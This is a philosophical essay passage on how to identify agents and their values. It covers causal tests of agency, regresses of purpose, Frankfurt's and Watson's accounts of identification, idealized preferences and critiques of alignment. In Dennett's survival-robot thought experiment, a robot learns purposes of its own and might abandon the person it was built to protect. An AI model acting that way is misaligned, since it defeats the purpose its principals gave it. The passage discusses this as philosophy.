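Besides observing which things vary together, we can study a system by changing something and seeing how the system responds. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is, roughly, a system that would adapt its behavior if its actions affected the world differently. A firm, for example, would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe doesn't fit the definition, because it wouldn't be bigger if the pipe were wider.

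Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it moves the way it intended with probability 0.75 and the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it tries to go left, its chance is 0.30. If we make the left the likely place for the cheese and let the mouse learn this, it will start going left. It will also start going left if we leave the cheese alone and make the ice so slippery that it usually moves the opposite way.

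The method can also separate what the mouse wants from its means of getting it. If we arrange things so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse has no reason to adapt to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means. This improves on the search for short descriptions, which considers only what a system actually does and could mistake the well-fitting rock for an agent.

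The test is less helpful with the watering can. If roses started to thrive on dry soil and Ruth found out, she would decide to water less. The can would still pour when she tipped it, and her arm would still do whatever she decided, so neither adapts. The test picks out Ruth's decision and treats her arm and the can alike, as fixed links between the decision and the flower bed.

In other cases the test includes more in the agent than we might expect. If someone replaced a heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat wouldn't adapt, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Similarly, a trained AI system whose behavior no longer changes generally isn't an agent by their definition, but the training process is.

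If we did the same with Ruth's sweet tooth, the process that created it would be natural selection. Her taste hasn't adapted to cheap sugar, but selection might change it over enough generations. The agent would then include her ancestors, and we would be back to a standard based on their reproduction. Kenton and colleagues say that including the creation process matters for detecting goal-directed behavior in simple agents. It is less clear that we should include it for a person who can change her own mind.

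The number of agents can also depend on how much detail we include in the model. In one common design for AI systems, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring. A model with all the variables has two agents, an actor that tries to do what the critic rates highly and a critic that tries to predict accurately. A model with fewer variables has one agent that seeks reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate. Their method also counts a person and a robot assistant as a single agent when they have exactly the same goal, but they consider this an error for future work to fix.

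Leaving variables out of a model can also change what an agent seems to want. If the model omits the thing the agent wants, the method will treat the causes of that thing as what it wants. Suppose Ruth eats chocolate to relax. If the model includes chocolate but not relaxation, she could appear to want chocolate for its own sake.

### Does it depend on who is looking?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that this kind of dependence is unavoidable. To decide whether something is an agent, we have to choose a boundary, a set of causal variables, and standards for what counts as really pursuing a goal and what counts as adapting. They call these choices, taken together, a reference frame.

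The boundary between an agent and its environment can depend on what the agent is doing. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, someone using a stick may treat it as part of herself or as an object. We can also say that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees has the goal of keeping it at 20, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. We need a further principle to dismiss these goals, and Dennett's intentional stance is one candidate.

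Whether a system adapts similarly depends on what we count as adapting. A system that always gives the same output for a given input adapts if any change in output counts, since it does different things in different situations, but not if it has to change the rule it follows. A Ruth with no memory would adapt to dry soil only in the first sense.

The argument shows that nobody can find an agent without making choices, but Abel and colleagues also call those choices arbitrary. That doesn't follow from the existence of several plausible frames. They mention a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. One could describe the wall as taking the action of falling, but this is a poor description because the energy came from the ball. They also acknowledge that their argument is purely philosophical, that they have no exact definition of a frame, and that it is unclear how to choose one.

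*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that, on this view, agency depends on an observer's perspective and is not an objective feature of a system. It proposes looking instead at how a system processes information, and limits agency to the highest of three levels of processing.

A train's speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet there is an objective fact about how fast it is moving relative to the platform. Similarly, an agent's goals could depend on where we draw its boundary without being arbitrary. But physicists can calculate the train's speed in one frame from its speed in another, so observers on the platform and on a second train can agree about everything that matters. Nobody has a similar rule for turning the goals of Ruth without her watering can into the goals of Ruth with it, let alone the goals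 of Ruth into those of her household.

*Agency in Physics* (2020) makes a related point about causes, using the example of a gas being compressed. A person may push the piston, or wind may press down on the gas. When we call the person an agent, we leave the physical causes of her push out of the account. That may be sensible, but it is something we do in describing the event.

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) usefully separates the question of whether a system has a stable inside and outside from the question of whether its choices affect what happens outside. A machine that can only ever do one thing may have a clear boundary and look busy, but it has no control over anything. So even a perfect method for finding boundaries wouldn't by itself identify agents, and finding out what those agents value would take a further step.

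### When the boundary moves

Sometimes where we draw the boundary makes no difference to the agent's values. Ruth wants her roses to live whether or not the watering can is part of her. Counting the insulin pump as part of her probably makes no difference either, because it has no aims that compete with hers.

Where we draw the boundary matters when the possible systems have different aims. If we draw it around the circuits behind Ruth's craving, the system succeeds when she eats chocolate. If we draw it around her household, and her husband wanted a child, the system might have no settled view about children, even though Ruth has one. If we include the app that reorders her chocolate, we may bring in the aims of a company that wants to sell her more of it.

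Ruth also has a boundary in time. Suppose the chocolate is worth 3 to her this evening and costs her 5 in later years, on whatever scale we use. If the agent is Ruth this evening, the chocolate is worth 3 and she makes no mistake by eating it. If the agent is Ruth over her whole life, it is worth

3 − 5 = −2

and she does make a mistake. The facts about the chocolate are the same in both cases.

We can't decide between them just by looking at how Ruth behaves. Suppose that in the morning she puts the chocolate on a high shelf because she knows what she will want at nine that evening. If she learned that she would fetch a chair, she would hide it somewhere else. She is adapting to her evening self much as the mouse adapts to the ice. If we describe her day hour by hour, she may look like two agents with opposed goals, one hiding the chocolate and the other looking for it. Over a year, she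 may look like one agent who mostly looks after her health and sometimes fails. To choose between these descriptions, we would already have to know whether what she wants at nine counts as one of her values.

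## Must every purpose come from a further purpose?

One way to find out whether Ruth values something is to ask what she wants it for. She mixes compost to feed her roses, and she feeds the roses because she wants a garden. If we can ask the same question about every answer, we may never reach anything she values.

The question also arises for tools and organs. A hammer gets its purpose from a carpenter, so we can ask where the carpenter got his. A heart has a purpose because of what it does for a body, so we can ask what the body is for. The regresses for wants, tools and organs are different, and stopping one needn't stop the others.

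### Wanting one thing for the sake of another

Aristotle says in Book I, chapter 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that if we chose everything for the sake of something else, the series would go on to infinity and our desire would be empty. Each step in the series gives Ruth a reason only if she already wants the next thing, so nothing in it explains why she wants any of them. The regress is vicious for the same reason as Anne's chain of borrowed sugar.

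Nobody could have an endless series of wants, because a person's mind is finite. If Ruth has n ends and wants each only for the sake of another, then tracing her reasons from one end to the next must lead back to an earlier end within n steps. The realistic danger is therefore that her purposes form a circle. She might work only for the money, want the money only to pay for a car, and need the car only to get to work. Unless she also wants one of these for itself, she has no reason to keep pursuing any of them.

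Aristotle goes on to speak of a single highest good, and critics often object that the regress doesn't show there is one. It supports the claim that

for every chain of reasons, there is an end at which it stops

but a single highest good requires that

there is an end at which every chain of reasons stops.

Even if every chain of purposes ends somewhere, the chains needn't all end in the same place. Ruth may mix compost for the sake of her garden and drive her father to the doctor for his sake, with no further purpose in either case. Some readers defend Aristotle by pointing out that he says only that *if* there is an end we want for itself, and we want everything else for its sake, then it is the highest good. On this reading he makes no mistake, but he needs another argument to show that there is only one such end.

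If we only want to identify Ruth's values, her chains of purposes can stop at several different points. A bigger problem is that a chain can stop in the wrong place. If we ask Ruth what the chocolate is for, she may say that it tastes good, and that needs no further reason. So wanting something for its own sake doesn't make it one of her true values. Her values may also appear before the end of a chain. Aristotle allows that we want some things, such as honor, both for themselves and for something else, and Ruth's solitude may be like this.

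### Original and derived

The dialogue by Ramana and colleagues distinguishes the "derived teleology" of a hammer from the "original teleology" of a living system. Suppose Ruth starts using the hammer as a doorstop. Steve thinks most philosophers would say there is no deep fact about whether it has lost the function of driving nails, and that it depends on what people intend. He doubts they would say the same about a heart.

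But the carpenter's purposes must have come from somewhere too, and the usual answer is evolution. Evolution has no purposes of its own, so it seems unable to supply the carpenter's.

Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem in terms of meaning. They use "intentionality" to mean being about something, as the word "chocolate" on a shopping list is about chocolate. According to John Searle, the list has only derived intentionality, because the ink means something only to people who use it. Ruth's thought about chocolate has original, or intrinsic, intentionality, because it is about chocolate whether or not anyone interprets it.

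Searle used this distinction to argue that computers can't think. On his account, a computer's states are about things only because its programmer's thoughts are. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, calls this one of the most influential arguments on the subject. Most defenders of thinking machines reply that a computer's intentionality isn't derived. Daniel Dennett accepts that it is derived but argues that ours is too.

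### The vending machine and the robot

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, begins with an American vending machine that accepts quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a certain state, and it releases a drink. A good enough slug (fake coin) puts it into the same state, and everyone would call that a mistake. The laws of physics apply to the slug and the quarter alike, so accepting the slug is a mistake only because the people who designed, own and use the machine want it to detect quarters.

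Now suppose the machine goes to Panama. Vending machines can't tell the quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from US quarters, because American mints struck them from the same stock. There the machine sells drinks for quarter-balboas, and a US quarter counts as a slug, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett says that if the local Pepsi franchise chose the machine for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, it is right to accept even the first one. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance doesn't mean anything, but later ones will once people start to rely on it.

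Dennett thinks the same is true of people. Suppose someone takes Jones to a planet where the animals that look like horses belong to a different species. When Jones sees one, he might wrongly believe that it is a horse or rightly believe that it is one of the local animals. Searle, Fodor and Dretske would say that there is a fact about which of these he believes, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks there may be no such fact.

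He supports this with a story about a robot. You want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you arrange to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need power and protection for about 400 years. You could install it somewhere with plenty of sunlight and water, but someone might build a freeway there, so you put it inside a giant robot that can move. Since you'll be asleep, the robot has to find energy, anticipate danger and make its own plans. It may have to compete or ally with other people's robots, one of which might persuade it to abandon its mission.

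On Searle's view, all of the robot's purposes are derived, because you built it to preserve you. But Dawkins describes human beings in much the same way, as survival machines for their genes. If the robot's purposes are derived from yours, ours seem to be derived from those of our genes, which can't think. Dennett accepts this, and says that if anything has original intentionality, it is natural selection, which has no foresight and doesn't represent anything.

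In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) says he was surprised that philosophers dismissed the idea as too radical, because the biology behind it isn't controversial. But philosophers can accept the biology and still reject his conclusion, because you had a purpose when you built the robot and genes had none when they built Ruth. Dennett replies that selection favored hearts because they pump, so it responded to a reason even though nobody had that reason in mind.

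This view commits Dennett to a conclusion that is hard to accept. When two interpretations of a trait's function are equally well supported, neither is the right one, and he says the same about the meaning of thoughts. People can ask an engineer what a part is for, but there is "no ultimate User's Manual" for an organism. If the evidence were equally good for saying that Ruth's taste is for sweetness and that it is for calories, there would be nothing more to find out about which it is for.

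### Can selection explain why anyone has a mind?

Nanay objects that Dennett relies on a disputed claim in biology. If our intentionality is derived from natural selection, then selection must at least help to explain why we have it. Elliott Sober argues that selection can't explain why an individual has a trait, because it only eliminates. Suppose an animal has two offspring, a female with a useful new trait and a male without it, who dies young. The female has a daughter with the same trait. The daughter has it because she inherited her mother's mutation, and she would have had it even if her uncle had lived.

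Karen Neander replies that selection can explain more when its effects accumulate. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose an organ requires two mutations, A and then B, and that B occurs in one birth in a million. There are a million births in each generation, and one animal in a thousand carries A. The average number of carriers born with B in each generation is

1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/1,000

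so the two mutations come together about once in a thousand generations. If selection has already spread A to every animal, they come together about once per generation. The deaths of animals without A therefore help to explain why later animals have the whole organ.

I find Neander's reply convincing as far as it goes, but it doesn't rescue Dennett.

Nanay points out that an outside explanation is necessary for derived intentionality but not sufficient. If Ruth's parents met because of a delayed train, the delay helps explain why she exists, but it doesn't give her a purpose.

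### Purposes that nobody expressed

Millikan agrees with Dennett that natural selection explains our purposes, but she doesn't think this makes them borrowed. In *Naturalizing Intentionality*, Millikan (2014) explains that she calls functions "proper" after the Latin *proprius*, meaning "own". A heart's function belongs to the heart because of what earlier hearts did, and nobody had to assign it.

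Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, applies this to the question of how anyone can follow a rule. Dennett quotes a line from her draft: "The root purposing here must be unexpressed purposing." If every purpose had to be expressed in words or thoughts, and their meaning depended on a further expressed purpose, the series would never end. Unexpressed purposes, such as a male hoverfly's, avoid this regress. He intercepts females in flight by a rule that he can't state or think about. His ancestors reproduced because they flew that way, so he has the biological purpose of following the rule, and he can fail at it.

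Both philosophers therefore end the series at a process that has no aims in mind. They disagree about whether that process produces definite purposes. For Dennett, working out what selection designed something to do is a matter of interpretation. Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, replies that it is a matter of history, and that interpretation depends on that history.

Millikan argues that an animal's sensible behavior so far gives us no reason to expect more of it unless we think something designed the animal to behave sensibly. Similarly, if the marks on one corner of a sheet of paper looked like the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm, we would expect the rest of the sheet to look like the rest of Stockholm only if we thought it was a map. Her argument explains well why we trust predictions about the animal's behavior. It is less clear that it shows what a purpose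 is, since someone who understood the animal's brain could make the same predictions without knowing the animal's history.

Millikan also points out that a lack of evidence about the past doesn't make the past indeterminate. She accepts that what selection favored is sometimes vague, but thinks the vagueness is usually confined to particular cases. Unfortunately, Ruth's taste for sweets, with its four possible functions, is one of those cases.

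Even a definite original purpose might not be one of Ruth's values. Metapsychology's *Varieties of Meaning*, a review of Millikan's book of that name, reports that she gives conscious and biological purposes equal status. If Ruth has decided not to blink while an optician puts drops in her eyes, her decision has a purpose, and so does the reflex that makes her blink. Neither purpose comes from a further purpose, so we need some other reason to say that the decision reflects her values and the reflex doesn't.

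Dennett describes a newly hatched cuckoo that rolls the other eggs out of the nest. The cuckoo does this without knowing the reason, which is that the other chicks would compete with it for food. He thinks we still have to ask how far the reason is the cuckoo's own.

### Being part of something larger

Some writers on agency and AI treat a person as something like an organ of a family, a society or an ecosystem, who does well when her goals fit those of the larger system. Ruth's purpose might then come from her roles as a daughter and an employee. But we can also ask what her employer is for, and what the economy is for. If a purpose always has to come from a role in something larger, the series of purposes either goes on forever or reaches a whole that isn't part of anything larger and so has no purpose from which the others could come.

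One response is that the levels serve one another. For example, a cell makes the enzymes that keep it going. Another is that everything ultimately serves whatever lies behind the laws of nature. But Ruth obeys the laws of nature whether she eats the chocolate or throws it away, so if obeying them were her purpose, she could never fail at it.

The upward series can also include purposes that aren't the agent's own. Suppose Ruth's job is to write advertisements for a candy firm. The firm's purpose and her role in it are clear, but she may not care whether anyone buys candy. We wouldn't learn more about what she cares about by finding out what the economy is for.

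Goals can depend on something larger in another way. An observer might say that a growing ice crystal has the goal of growing, or that people have the goal of spreading their genes, because only things that last or spread are around to be observed. Some alignment researchers call these "revealed" goals, in contrast to internal goals, which an agent represents in its own model of the world. A worm with 302 neurons can't have the internal goal of getting a job, because it has no concept of a job, but an observer with a richer language could attribute to it goals that it can't represent.

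This doesn't have to start a regress, because an observer needs concepts to describe the worm's goals but doesn't need a still larger observer to describe her own goals. A regress would start only if the observer's concepts also got their meaning from someone else's description. Ruth's case raises a more familiar difficulty, because her revealed goal would be to spread her genes, and her decision about children would again count as a failure.

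### Four ways a series can go

Suppose we ask where a purpose comes from, then ask the same about each answer. We may get new answers forever or come back to an earlier one. Otherwise we must stop, either at something that has no purpose or at something whose purpose doesn't come from any other purpose.

An endless series of purposes would be a vicious regress here, since we are asking how any purposes come to exist. But the purposes of living things and their tools don't form an endless series, because life on Earth had a beginning.

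A loop of purposes doesn't help if each member only borrows its purpose from another. If Anne got her sugar from Breanna, and Breanna got the same sugar from Anne, we still don't know why there is any sugar. But some loops don't involve borrowing. On the organizational account, the heart and the rest of the body maintain each other, and this is supposed to create the heart's function rather than pass on one that the body already had. One can doubt that it does, but for reasons other than circularity. Ruth's work and solitude can also support each other without a problem, provided she cares about at least one of them for itself.

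A chain of purposes could end in something purposeless if purposes can be made as well as borrowed. The sugar in Anne's chain, for example, could have come from sugar beets, which made it from water and carbon dioxide. Natural selection could likewise produce purposes without having any, so the fact that evolution doesn't want anything is no objection to Millikan. A critic would have to show that selection doesn't produce purposes, which Bedau's crystals and Nguyen's assembled cell suggest.

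If selection does produce them, the series stops at an original purpose, and a purposeless process explains how that purpose arose. The puzzle about the carpenter then depends on an ambiguity in "comes from". The hammer's purpose depends on what the carpenter wants, whereas evolution only helps to explain why he has his purposes.

Just declaring that some purposes are original would stop the series, but it isn't enough, because it would be like saying that sugar simply appeared in Devi's kitchen. Searle needs to explain what Ruth's thought has that her shopping list lacks. The functional accounts are at least attempts to explain this.

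### What is a credit-scoring program for?

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) raise a similar question about AI. In their example, a neural network called SmartCredit gives a woman named Lucie a credit score of 550 out of 1,000, and her bank refuses her a mortgage. They ask what makes the output a claim that Lucie is a high risk, and not just a number.

They answer in part that a state makes a claim because its function is to produce judgments that guide action. They compare the program to wasps that people have trained to find explosives by lacing TNT with sugar. On this view, a wasp that flies toward the smell is classifying something as smelling of TNT. They list three possible sources of an AI system's function but don't argue for any of them.

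The function could come from the designers' intentions. This series is short and harmless, since it stops where the designers' own purposes stop, but it leaves SmartCredit in the same position as the hammer. It may also be unclear what those intentions require. The designers want to know how creditworthy people are, but they trained the network to match the scores that human assessors gave in millions of old cases. If the assessors were prejudiced against a certain neighborhood, a network that copied them would do well in training but wouldn't do what the designers wanted.

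Alternatively, we could treat SmartCredit more like a wasp and ask what helps it survive. Cappelen and Dever note that "survival" would need a new meaning here. It could mean that the bank keeps using the same trained network, or that it keeps replacing the network with improved versions. Either way, SmartCredit doesn't maintain itself as an organism does. It lasts as long as the bank finds it useful, so a purpose that looked like its own depends on the bank's purposes.

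The function could also belong to the people and the AI together, but then we would have to say which people. The bank and SmartCredit make up one such system, and if we include Lucie, we get a system whose members want different things. We don't need to ask what the combined system is for in a larger system, because the people in it already have purposes. But if the combined system's goals come from those people, the goals are no more SmartCredit's own than before.

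Cappelen and Dever suggest choosing whichever option would give the system's interpreters the most knowledge. That is a reasonable way to decide what an output means, which is their question. It wouldn't tell us what an AI system values, because the answer could change with the interpreters' needs, much as what counted as a mistake for the vending machine changed when it moved to Panama.

A system might also acquire purposes by learning. Dretske told Dennett that an artifact could acquire original intentionality but couldn't have it from the moment of its creation. The survival robot's engineers would assign its first functions, and it could then gain others by learning from its surroundings. Fodor objects that this requires a sharp line between the learning period, when a state is still acquiring its meaning, and the time afterwards, when it can be mistaken. He questions whether one exists.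 Some neural networks more or less have such a line, because their developers stop training and fix the weights.

Dennett objects that if learning can give a state its own function, then natural selection should be able to do the same for innate states over many generations. Dretske rejects this because he doesn't believe in innate concepts or beliefs. But one could accept Dennett's comparison and conclude that both processes create original purposes. In that case, the robot might spend two centuries learning to protect something other than your capsule. If it left you behind in 2300, it would fail at the purpose you gave it but succeed at one of its own.

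## Why should an agent accept its function as its own value?

Suppose a biologist proves that the purpose of Ruth's taste for sweets is to get calories, and that this purpose doesn't derive from any further purpose. Ruth can accept the proof and still ask why she should care. This is a difficulty for functional accounts, but it doesn't show that their rivals are right, because accounts that start from Ruth's own desires face a version of the same question.

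### Wanting to want

In 1971 Harry Frankfurt proposed a way to tell which desires are really a person's own. People have desires about their desires, and sometimes they want a particular desire to move them to act. Frankfurt called this a second-order volition. He compared two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates his addiction and always fights it, but never succeeds. The other, whom Frankfurt called a "wanton", takes the drug and doesn't care which of his desires moves him. The addict who fights has sided with his desire to abstain, so he can say that the craving moves him against his will, even though the craving is his.

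Ruth is a mild case of Frankfurt's unwilling addict. She wants chocolate, but she also wants that desire not to move her. On Frankfurt's account she identifies with the wish to abstain, so eating the chocolate is a lapse. She can fail to meet this standard even though it comes from her, and applying it doesn't require knowing the function of her desire for sweets.

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked what gives the higher desire its authority. A desire about a desire is still a desire, so adding one to Ruth's conflict just adds another competing desire. She might be a wanton about her second-order desires, meaning that she doesn't care which of them wins. In the office version of her story, she wants to stop wanting sugar because her colleagues have given it up, and she may also wish she cared less about fitting in. If her wish to be rid of the craving needs a third-order desire to make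 it hers, the third-order desire needs a fourth-order one, and so on. As in Anne's chain of borrowed sugar, each desire depends on the next for its authority, and none has authority of its own.

Frankfurt had anticipated this objection. He said that a person can end the series of higher-order desires by committing herself decisively to a desire, because her commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson thought this was either arbitrary or an admission that commitment is what makes a desire a person's own. If commitment does that, Ruth can commit herself directly to giving up chocolate, and the hierarchy of desires is unnecessary.

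*Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) follows Frankfurt's later attempts to answer. One compares commitment to checking a sum. Someone who adds up a column of figures could check it forever, but stopping isn't arbitrary if her results agree and she has no reason to expect a different one. Ruth could likewise stop reflecting once she finds no conflict and expects none.

The comparison with checking a sum helps less than it seems to. A sum has a right answer whether or not anyone checks it, and getting the same result repeatedly is evidence that the result is correct. If Ruth reviews her resolution ten times and endorses it every time, this may only reflect the influence of the same colleagues. She also can't settle a question just by deciding that it is closed.

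In 1992 Frankfurt turned to what he called satisfaction. A person is satisfied with a desire, roughly, when she has no tendency to change how she is. Since satisfaction is the absence of this tendency rather than a further attitude, it needs no higher attitude to support it. Peeters grants that this stops the regress but objects that it conflicts with Frankfurt's own view of a person as someone who actively takes charge of her will.

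Ruth isn't satisfied with her craving now, since she wishes she didn't have it. But at seventy she might be too tired to mind it. She would then have no tendency to change, so by Frankfurt's test the craving would have become hers, whether she had come to love her evening chocolate or had just given up. By the same test, the office resolution is hers for as long as she stays in that office and doesn't think about it.

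People may also identify with whatever flatters them. Peeters imagines a student who is jealous of a classmate's better grade but identifies with his wish to congratulate the classmate. He may only be protecting how he wants to appear to others and to himself. David Velleman made a related point about Freud's patient the "Rat Man", who both loved and hated his father. On Velleman's reading, disowning the hatred made him ill. If Ruth says that the craving "isn't really me", she may be describing how she would like her colleagues to see her.

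### Valuing as a kind of judgment

Watson distinguished valuing something from merely desiring it by the source of the want, not by whether it is a higher-level want. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racket while seeing nothing good in doing so, not even a slight good that other considerations outweigh. A person's values, in contrast, are the principles and ends that she would put forward, when calm and not deceiving herself, as defining a good and defensible life.

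Watson's account avoids Frankfurt's regress because practical judgments are mostly about what to do. When Ruth decided not to have children, she presumably asked what sort of life was worth living, and only afterwards, if ever, which of her desires should win. The account also handles wants that people absorb from those around them well. Someone brought up to think divorce is wicked may feel guilty at the thought of it long after she has stopped seeing any reason to stay married. She doesn't value staying married, however moral her guilt seems. If Ruth sees nothing wrong with sugar when she thinks for herself, her resolution is the same sort of want.

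Chocolate is a harder case. Watson points out that we value some activities only because we have an appetite for them. Most people would consider it a loss to never feel hungry again and live on tasteless capsules. So Ruth could value her chocolate *because* she craves it. In the original story she says she doesn't value it, but at nine o'clock she may sincerely say that it is worth it. According to Watson, a desire can color a person's judgment while it lasts, and she will regret this when she is calm.

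But why should Ruth's judgment in a cool moment be decisive? At eleven in the morning she isn't tempted, and she may also have forgotten how long and lonely her evenings are. Choosing to ask her in the morning partly determines the answer.

### Who chooses the better conditions?

The same thing happens on a larger scale in coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal to idealize what people want before an AI acts on it. The proposal imagines people knowing more, thinking faster and being more like the people they wish they were, which all sound like improvements. But Ruth could learn more about diabetes or more about how much pleasure old people take in small treats, and her conclusion might depend on which she learned first. In the office version, her colleagues also partly shaped her idea of the person she wishes she were.

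*Alignment to What?*, an essay that defends natural law as a basis for AI alignment, turns this into a dilemma about what makes some conditions better than others. If people's preferences decide it, we are explaining preferences by preferences, and if something else does, preferences are not the foundation. The essay argues that in choosing his conditions, Yudkowsky relies on an unstated account of what is worth knowing and what it is to be a better person, and then presents that account as a result.

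Neither half of the dilemma is as damaging as the essay suggests. A preference about how to make decisions can correct a preference about sugar, and both can change as Ruth thinks. The procedure is circular, but she can still learn something from it, which is why Steiner was willing to accept a similar circle. As for the other half, a standard that isn't a preference needn't be a standard of human nature. If Ruth drinks from a glass she wrongly believes contains water, we can call this a mistake based only on the facts and what she already wants. The dilemma does have force when idealization goes beyond correcting false beliefs, as it nearly always does in practice.

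The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a more careful account of the difficulty. He examines a view he has leaned toward himself, that something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would favor it after a suitable process of idealization. On this view, her idealized attitudes *make* things valuable rather than detect values that were already there, so we can't choose the process by its record of finding the truth. If a person had her goals written in one place, as some imagined robots do, we could keep those fixed while we improved her knowledge, but then we wouldn't need to idealize her to find them.

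One option is to pick a process without consulting the person, and the obvious candidate is to consider what they would value with full information. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself who has it, with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate machines that reflect light in patterns and compute something no human can understand. He warns Carlsmith that choosing a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He could be right, or he could have become alien. The ordinary Carlsmith can't use full information to tell which, because he doesn't have it.

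Smaller cases raise the same doubt. A novel might contain no false statements and still turn nearly every reader into an egoist. Altruists who haven't read it would consider this brainwashing, while the converted readers would think they finally see clearly. We would need to know which group is right to decide whether the ideal process includes reading the novel, but the process was supposed to settle that question.

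Another option is to let Ruth's present attitudes choose the process. But she may be as divided about how to reflect as she is about chocolate, and she could be wrong about it too. If we ask instead which process an idealized Ruth would choose, we need to know which idealized Ruth to ask. We could require a process to ratify itself:

process I passes if the person who comes out of I would choose I

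Far too many processes pass the test of being approved by the person they produce. Suppose Ruth spends a year writing alone in a cottage and comes out sure that solitude is the best teacher. Suppose instead that she spends the year helping her sister with a new baby and comes out sure that nobody understands life until they have looked after a child. Either way, she approves of the year that shaped her. A thoroughly brainwashed person would also approve of the brainwashing.

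We might add supervisors, such as ten copies of Ruth who check each step of her reasoning for a thousand years. But a hundred copies could then check the ten, and Carlsmith finds no natural place to stop. The regress that Watson found in Frankfurt's account therefore recurs, with imaginary supervisors in place of higher-order desires.

Carlsmith still thinks reflection is useful. Different processes of reflection may mostly agree, and hardly any plausible version of a person will want to spend her life eating bricks. He treats his possible selves as advisers rather than judges. If Ruth learned that some idealized version of her would want four children, she could consider that fact along with others and still reject that version of herself. At some point she has to create her values by choosing, rather than discover them. He admits that he hasn't worked this out fully.

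The idea is an attractive description of how people come to care about things, but it leaves less room for error. If Ruth's choice makes something one of her values, it is hard to explain how that choice could be wrong. It is even harder to explain why her decision about children creates a value but her choice of chocolate at nine o'clock doesn't.

### Does function end the series?

*Alignment to What?* proposes to end the series with human nature. Such a standard needs no idealizing conditions, since it doesn't start from what anyone wants. If it also determined what Ruth should value, it would have a clear advantage.

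The essay opens by quoting G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) on the importance of knowing which question you are asking. This is a risky choice, because the book is best known for an argument against proposals of this kind. Moore pointed out that if "good" meant the same as some natural property, nobody could sensibly wonder whether a thing with that property was good, just as nobody can sensibly wonder whether a bachelor is unmarried. But people can sensibly wonder this about any natural property we propose. Ruth can be certain that her body evolved to have children and still ask whether it would be good to have them.

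One of Moore's examples was the theory that "good" means what we desire to desire. He replied that we can always ask whether it is good to desire to desire a thing. So the open-question argument applies to a theory of value based on Frankfurt's hierarchy as much as to one based on function. Its well-known weakness is that an open question shows that two expressions differ in meaning, but they may still refer to the same thing. People could once wonder whether water was H₂O, even though it was. Millikan could use this reply, as she does for Harvey and the heart. It leaves open the possibility that value is function but gives no reason to believe it, whereas a great deal of chemistry supports the claim that water is H₂O.

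Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, bring a related charge against research on AI. They use Moore's term "naturalistic fallacy" for inferring what ought to be the case from purely descriptive premises. For instance, few people always tell the truth, but it doesn't follow that lying is ethical. Their rule is roughly

(Nc ∧ Gc) → Np

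where Nc means that the conclusion is normative, Gc that the premises alone support it, and Np that at least one premise is normative. Systems that imitate people tend to break the rule. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the people who tweeted at it and was soon producing racist abuse. A robot wheelchair that copied pedestrians learned to keep to the right, but Kim and colleagues suspect that on a crowded New York street it would have learned to jostle.

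A functional account doesn't copy behavior, so it wouldn't have produced Tay. It can still break the rule:

Selection favored a taste for sweets because it led people to take in more calories.

So Ruth ought to eat the chocolate.

We could make the argument valid by adding the premise that people ought to do what their traits evolved to do, but Ruth was questioning that premise.

But a functional account that only describes what Ruth values commits no fallacy. "Ruth values solitude" is a descriptive statement, and so is "by the standard of her own values, this was a mistake", just as one can call a chess move a blunder without urging anybody to play chess. The account commits a fallacy when it moves from what some part of her is for to what *she* has reason to do. Kim and colleagues also suggest, without intending to, a useful role for facts about function. They want to anchor AI systems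 to values that need no deeper justification, including health. If Ruth already cares about her health, learning what her pancreas does gives her a reason to eat less chocolate, and the "ought" comes from that concern rather than from the biology.

### The wolf who can think

John McDowell's story about a wolf illustrates the difficulty for accounts like Foot's, which judge creatures by how their kind lives. Wolves need to cooperate to hunt, but a wolf that acquired reason could imagine doing something other than what comes naturally to him, such as hanging back during the hunt and still taking his share of the meat. If someone told him that wolves hunt in packs, he would already know that and would still want to know why he should.

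"Wolves hunt in packs" is a statement about a kind, like "human beings have 32 teeth", so it doesn't settle what a particular wolf will do. Foot would say that a wolf who hangs back is defective. A wolf who has gained the ability to reason can accept both claims. Before he could reason, his nature moved him to hunt without his questioning it. Now he can think about his nature, and he needs to see something in the hunt that makes it worth joining.

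A wolf has a reason to join the hunt if his pack is small and will go hungry without him, because he is hungry too. He has another if he is fond of the other wolves. But these reasons depend on what he already cares about, and a wolf who was neither hungry nor fond of anyone would lack both.

McDowell thought that someone with a good upbringing learns to see certain considerations as reasons and doesn't need to prove them to an outsider from facts about her species. So he didn't conclude that the thinking wolf may do as he likes. His view seems right about ordinary moral life. When Ruth gets up at night to help her father, she doesn't first ask what human beings are for. But his view relies on upbringing, and Ruth's upbringing also gave her a guilt about grandchildren, which she no longer trusts.

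### Standards that come with acting

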